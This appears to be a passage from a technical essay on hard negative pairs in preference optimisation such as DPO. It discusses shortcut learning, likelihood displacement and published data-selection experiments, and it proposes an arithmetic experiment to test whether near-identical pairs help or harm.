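| Alteration | Old-style test, ordinary | Old-style test, hard negatives | SugarCrepe, ordinary | SugarCrepe, hard negatives |
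|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swapping two words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Adding a negation (in SugarCrepe, an object or attribute) | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

The gains on word swaps shrink from 26 points to 5 once the cues are gone. In the last row, a model can get nearly everything right on the old test by rejecting any caption that contains "no" or "not".

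The same thing could happen with preference pairs. If a developer makes every rejected answer by corrupting a good one, the model can learn to detect corruption, much as it learns to tell two models apart from fixed-generator pairs. The developer could guard against this by starting from a wrong answer in half of the pairs and correcting it, so that traces of editing are equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

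### What hard pairs can do for preference data

If two answers differ only in correctness, training on the pair does not teach the model to favour length or layout. In the linear theory of shortcuts, training only on such pairs leaves the spurious weight at its initial value.

Adding clean pairs to ordinary data helps much less. In the earlier example, DPO gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.024. Adding one clean pair for every ordinary pair, with the same distribution of quality differences, lowers this weight only to 0.022, whereas the same number of ties lowered it to 0.011. Ties help more because they penalise any reliance on the spurious feature, while clean pairs contain no information about it. Hard pairs therefore need to replace ordinary pairs, not just be added to them.

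Labels are also less reliable when the two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if their rewards differ by 0.2, the worse answer wins 45 per cent of comparisons. These errors do less systematic harm than false negatives do in an encoder, because they go in both directions and mostly cancel, as they do with ties. A false negative always pushes apart two items that belong together.

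*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reduces the labelling problem by measuring outcomes. It trains a model to pick combinations of edits that make a web page more prominent in AI-written search answers. The chosen combination is the one with the best average score. The rejected one is the combination that differs from it by the fewest edits among those with significantly lower scores.

Other preference methods define hardness by reward instead of wording. In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) weight each rejected answer by the exponential of its estimated reward, the encoder formula with reward in place of similarity. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they report an average reward margin 89 per cent larger than under DPO and other methods, with comparable rewards for the answers themselves. They take the larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful answers, but margins can grow while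 answers get worse.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a moderately hard rejected answer, about two standard deviations below the mean reward of the model's own samples. In practice, it uses the worst of five samples. If rewards follow a normal distribution, that answer is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which makes it a somewhat harder negative than recommended. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ranks rejected answers from unrelated text (easiest) to the model's own low-temperature mistakes (hardest), and describes their effect on alignment as largely unexplored.

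### The tension, premise by premise

The argument that hard pairs cure shortcuts but cause likelihood displacement has four premises:

1. A preference loss learns shortcuts from differences between chosen and rejected answers.
2. Making the answers alike in everything except the wanted quality removes those differences.
3. The more alike two answers are, the more training lowers the chosen answer's probability.
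4. The lost probability goes to worse answers.

The form of the loss supports the first premise, and the second holds if the editing leaves no traces. The third and fourth depend on the ways in which the answers are alike.

Suppose an email gives the date of a meeting, the chosen answer is "The meeting is on Tuesday" and the rejected one is "The meeting is on Thursday". If each word is one token, the first four tokens are the same in both answers, so their log-probabilities cancel in the margin and only the last word affects the loss. Suppose the model gives Tuesday a probability of 60 per cent for the last word, Thursday 30 per cent and everything else 10 per cent.

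If training could change each word's raw score separately, a small step would raise Tuesday's score and lower Thursday's by the same amount. The log-probabilities would then change in the proportions +0.7 for Tuesday (the chosen answer), −1.3 for Thursday and −0.3 for every other word.

Real training also changes the hidden state, which can raise the scores of other words, and it changes weights that help produce the four shared words. Suppose Tuesday gains 0.3 nats but each of the four shared words loses 0.1. The chosen answer's total log-probability falls by 0.1, even though the model is more likely to write the right day when it gets there. For near-identical answers, the total can therefore be a misleading measure of harm.

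Words that both answers share after the point where they differ, such as "at noon" at the end, are a separate risk. The shared endings in the earlier tweet experiment showed this.

CHES, the hidden-state score that predicted displacement in real data, is exactly zero for the meeting pair, because the model predicts each word of both answers from identical hidden states. Many ordinary pairs with long rejected answers score higher than this. But if the score averages over tokens instead of summing, most pairs of different answers score below zero, and near-identical pairs rank close to the top. Whether a filter based on this score would keep or discard a one-word edit therefore depends on how the score handles length.

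### Similar wording and similar meaning

Evidence from real preference data counts against similar wording as the cause of displacement. The paper that introduced DPO-Positive had suggested that pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits lead to displacement. But when Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, or by the similarity of the last hidden states, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, though, so even its closest pairs may differ by much more than one word.

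Similarity in meaning is more strongly linked to harm. In the one-token tests, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moved probability to the opposite answer, but training it to prefer "Yes" over "No" mostly did not. Refusal rates dropped after training on data in which most pairs contained two refusals. Those answers shared the wanted quality and could differ in everything else, which is the opposite of an ideal hard negative. Training on such a pair may teach the model a stylistic shortcut and also make it less likely to refuse at all.

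*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen answer and others with a similar meaning more likely, but hardly changed the likelihood of unrelated answers.

The third premise is therefore too broad, and the fourth often fails when the two answers have opposite meanings. The tension is most plausible where the model represents right and wrong answers similarly, as with "51" and "57" in a sum. If the chosen number loses probability, much of that probability may go to other wrong numbers.

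### Experiments on difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues report in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) that difficult pairs make DPO worse. They split a preference dataset in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. After three such splits, they ranked the pairs by average held-out loss and called those with the highest loss difficult.

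Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, training on only the easier pairs gave better chat models than training on all of them. On UltraFeedback, keeping the easier half raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Larger models could use more of the harder pairs. On a smaller dataset, training on the easiest 64 per cent of pairs worked best for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

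Difficulty in this sense is different from similarity. Two nearly identical answers have a margin close to zero, so their loss is about 0.693. Only pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a higher loss. Gao and colleagues show three of the hardest pairs, and at least two seem mislabelled, because the chosen answer rambles and the rejected one is short and correct. But flipping the labels of the hardest 40 per cent did not help, so labelling errors are probably not the main cause. Keeping only the easier half may also discard many near-identical pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those were harmful.

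The filter may even strengthen shortcuts. In the three easiest pairs shown, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is full of giggles and stage directions, whereas in two of the hardest pairs the chosen answer is chatty. If these examples are typical, removing the hardest pairs makes style a more reliable cue. The filter also lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 30.4 per cent with ordinary DPO to 14.5 per cent with the easier half of the pairs, partly because the model trained on that half ignored the required answer format. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs raised the score to 28.6 per cent.

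Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of each answer in a pair separately. They ranked five answers per prompt with a reward model, then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Quality of the answer that varies | Chosen answer varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected answer varies, chosen is the best |
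|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen answers helped a lot, but improving the rejected answers, which makes them harder negatives as measured by reward, hurt slightly. In another test that kept the chosen answers the same, reducing the average reward gap from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points.

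This seems to contradict the delta-learning result, where mediocre chosen answers worked well as long as the rejected ones were worse. Different benchmarks may explain part of the difference. As the quality of the chosen answers improved from low to best, the GSM8K score rose only from 79.3 to 80.4 and the instruction-following score from 76.5 to 77.4. The quality of chosen answers may matter most for chat style, whereas the delta-learning experiments averaged scores across 11 benchmarks.

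### The missing experiment

No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to vary how similar the two answers are and measure both shortcut reliance and the chosen answer's likelihood. The closest recent work on likelihood is *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used length-normalised DPO plus a term that rewards the chosen answer's likelihood. The implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed within 0.08 of zero, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. Performance still dropped on some tasks outside the training target. The paper did not test training without the term, so its results can't show how much displacement the term prevented.

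A direct test could use arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Every version of the dataset would have the same prompts and chosen answers, but a different kind of rejected answer:

- the chosen solution with one wrong number
- a paraphrase of the chosen solution with the same error
- an independently written wrong solution
- another correct solution

Bullet points could serve as the planted shortcut. They would appear more often in the chosen answers than in the paraphrased and independent ones, while the one-number edit would keep the chosen answer's layout.

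After training each model to the same average margin, researchers would measure accuracy on pairs where only the wrong answer has bullet points. They would also track the chosen answer's log-probability separately for words the two answers share and words that differ, and sample new solutions to see where any lost probability went. They would then repeat the runs with a likelihood term to test whether it makes hard pairs safer.

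If the tension is real, the edits that change one number should make the model rely least on bullet points and lower the probability of the correct number the most. If similar meaning causes the harm, the pairs of correct solutions should do worse.
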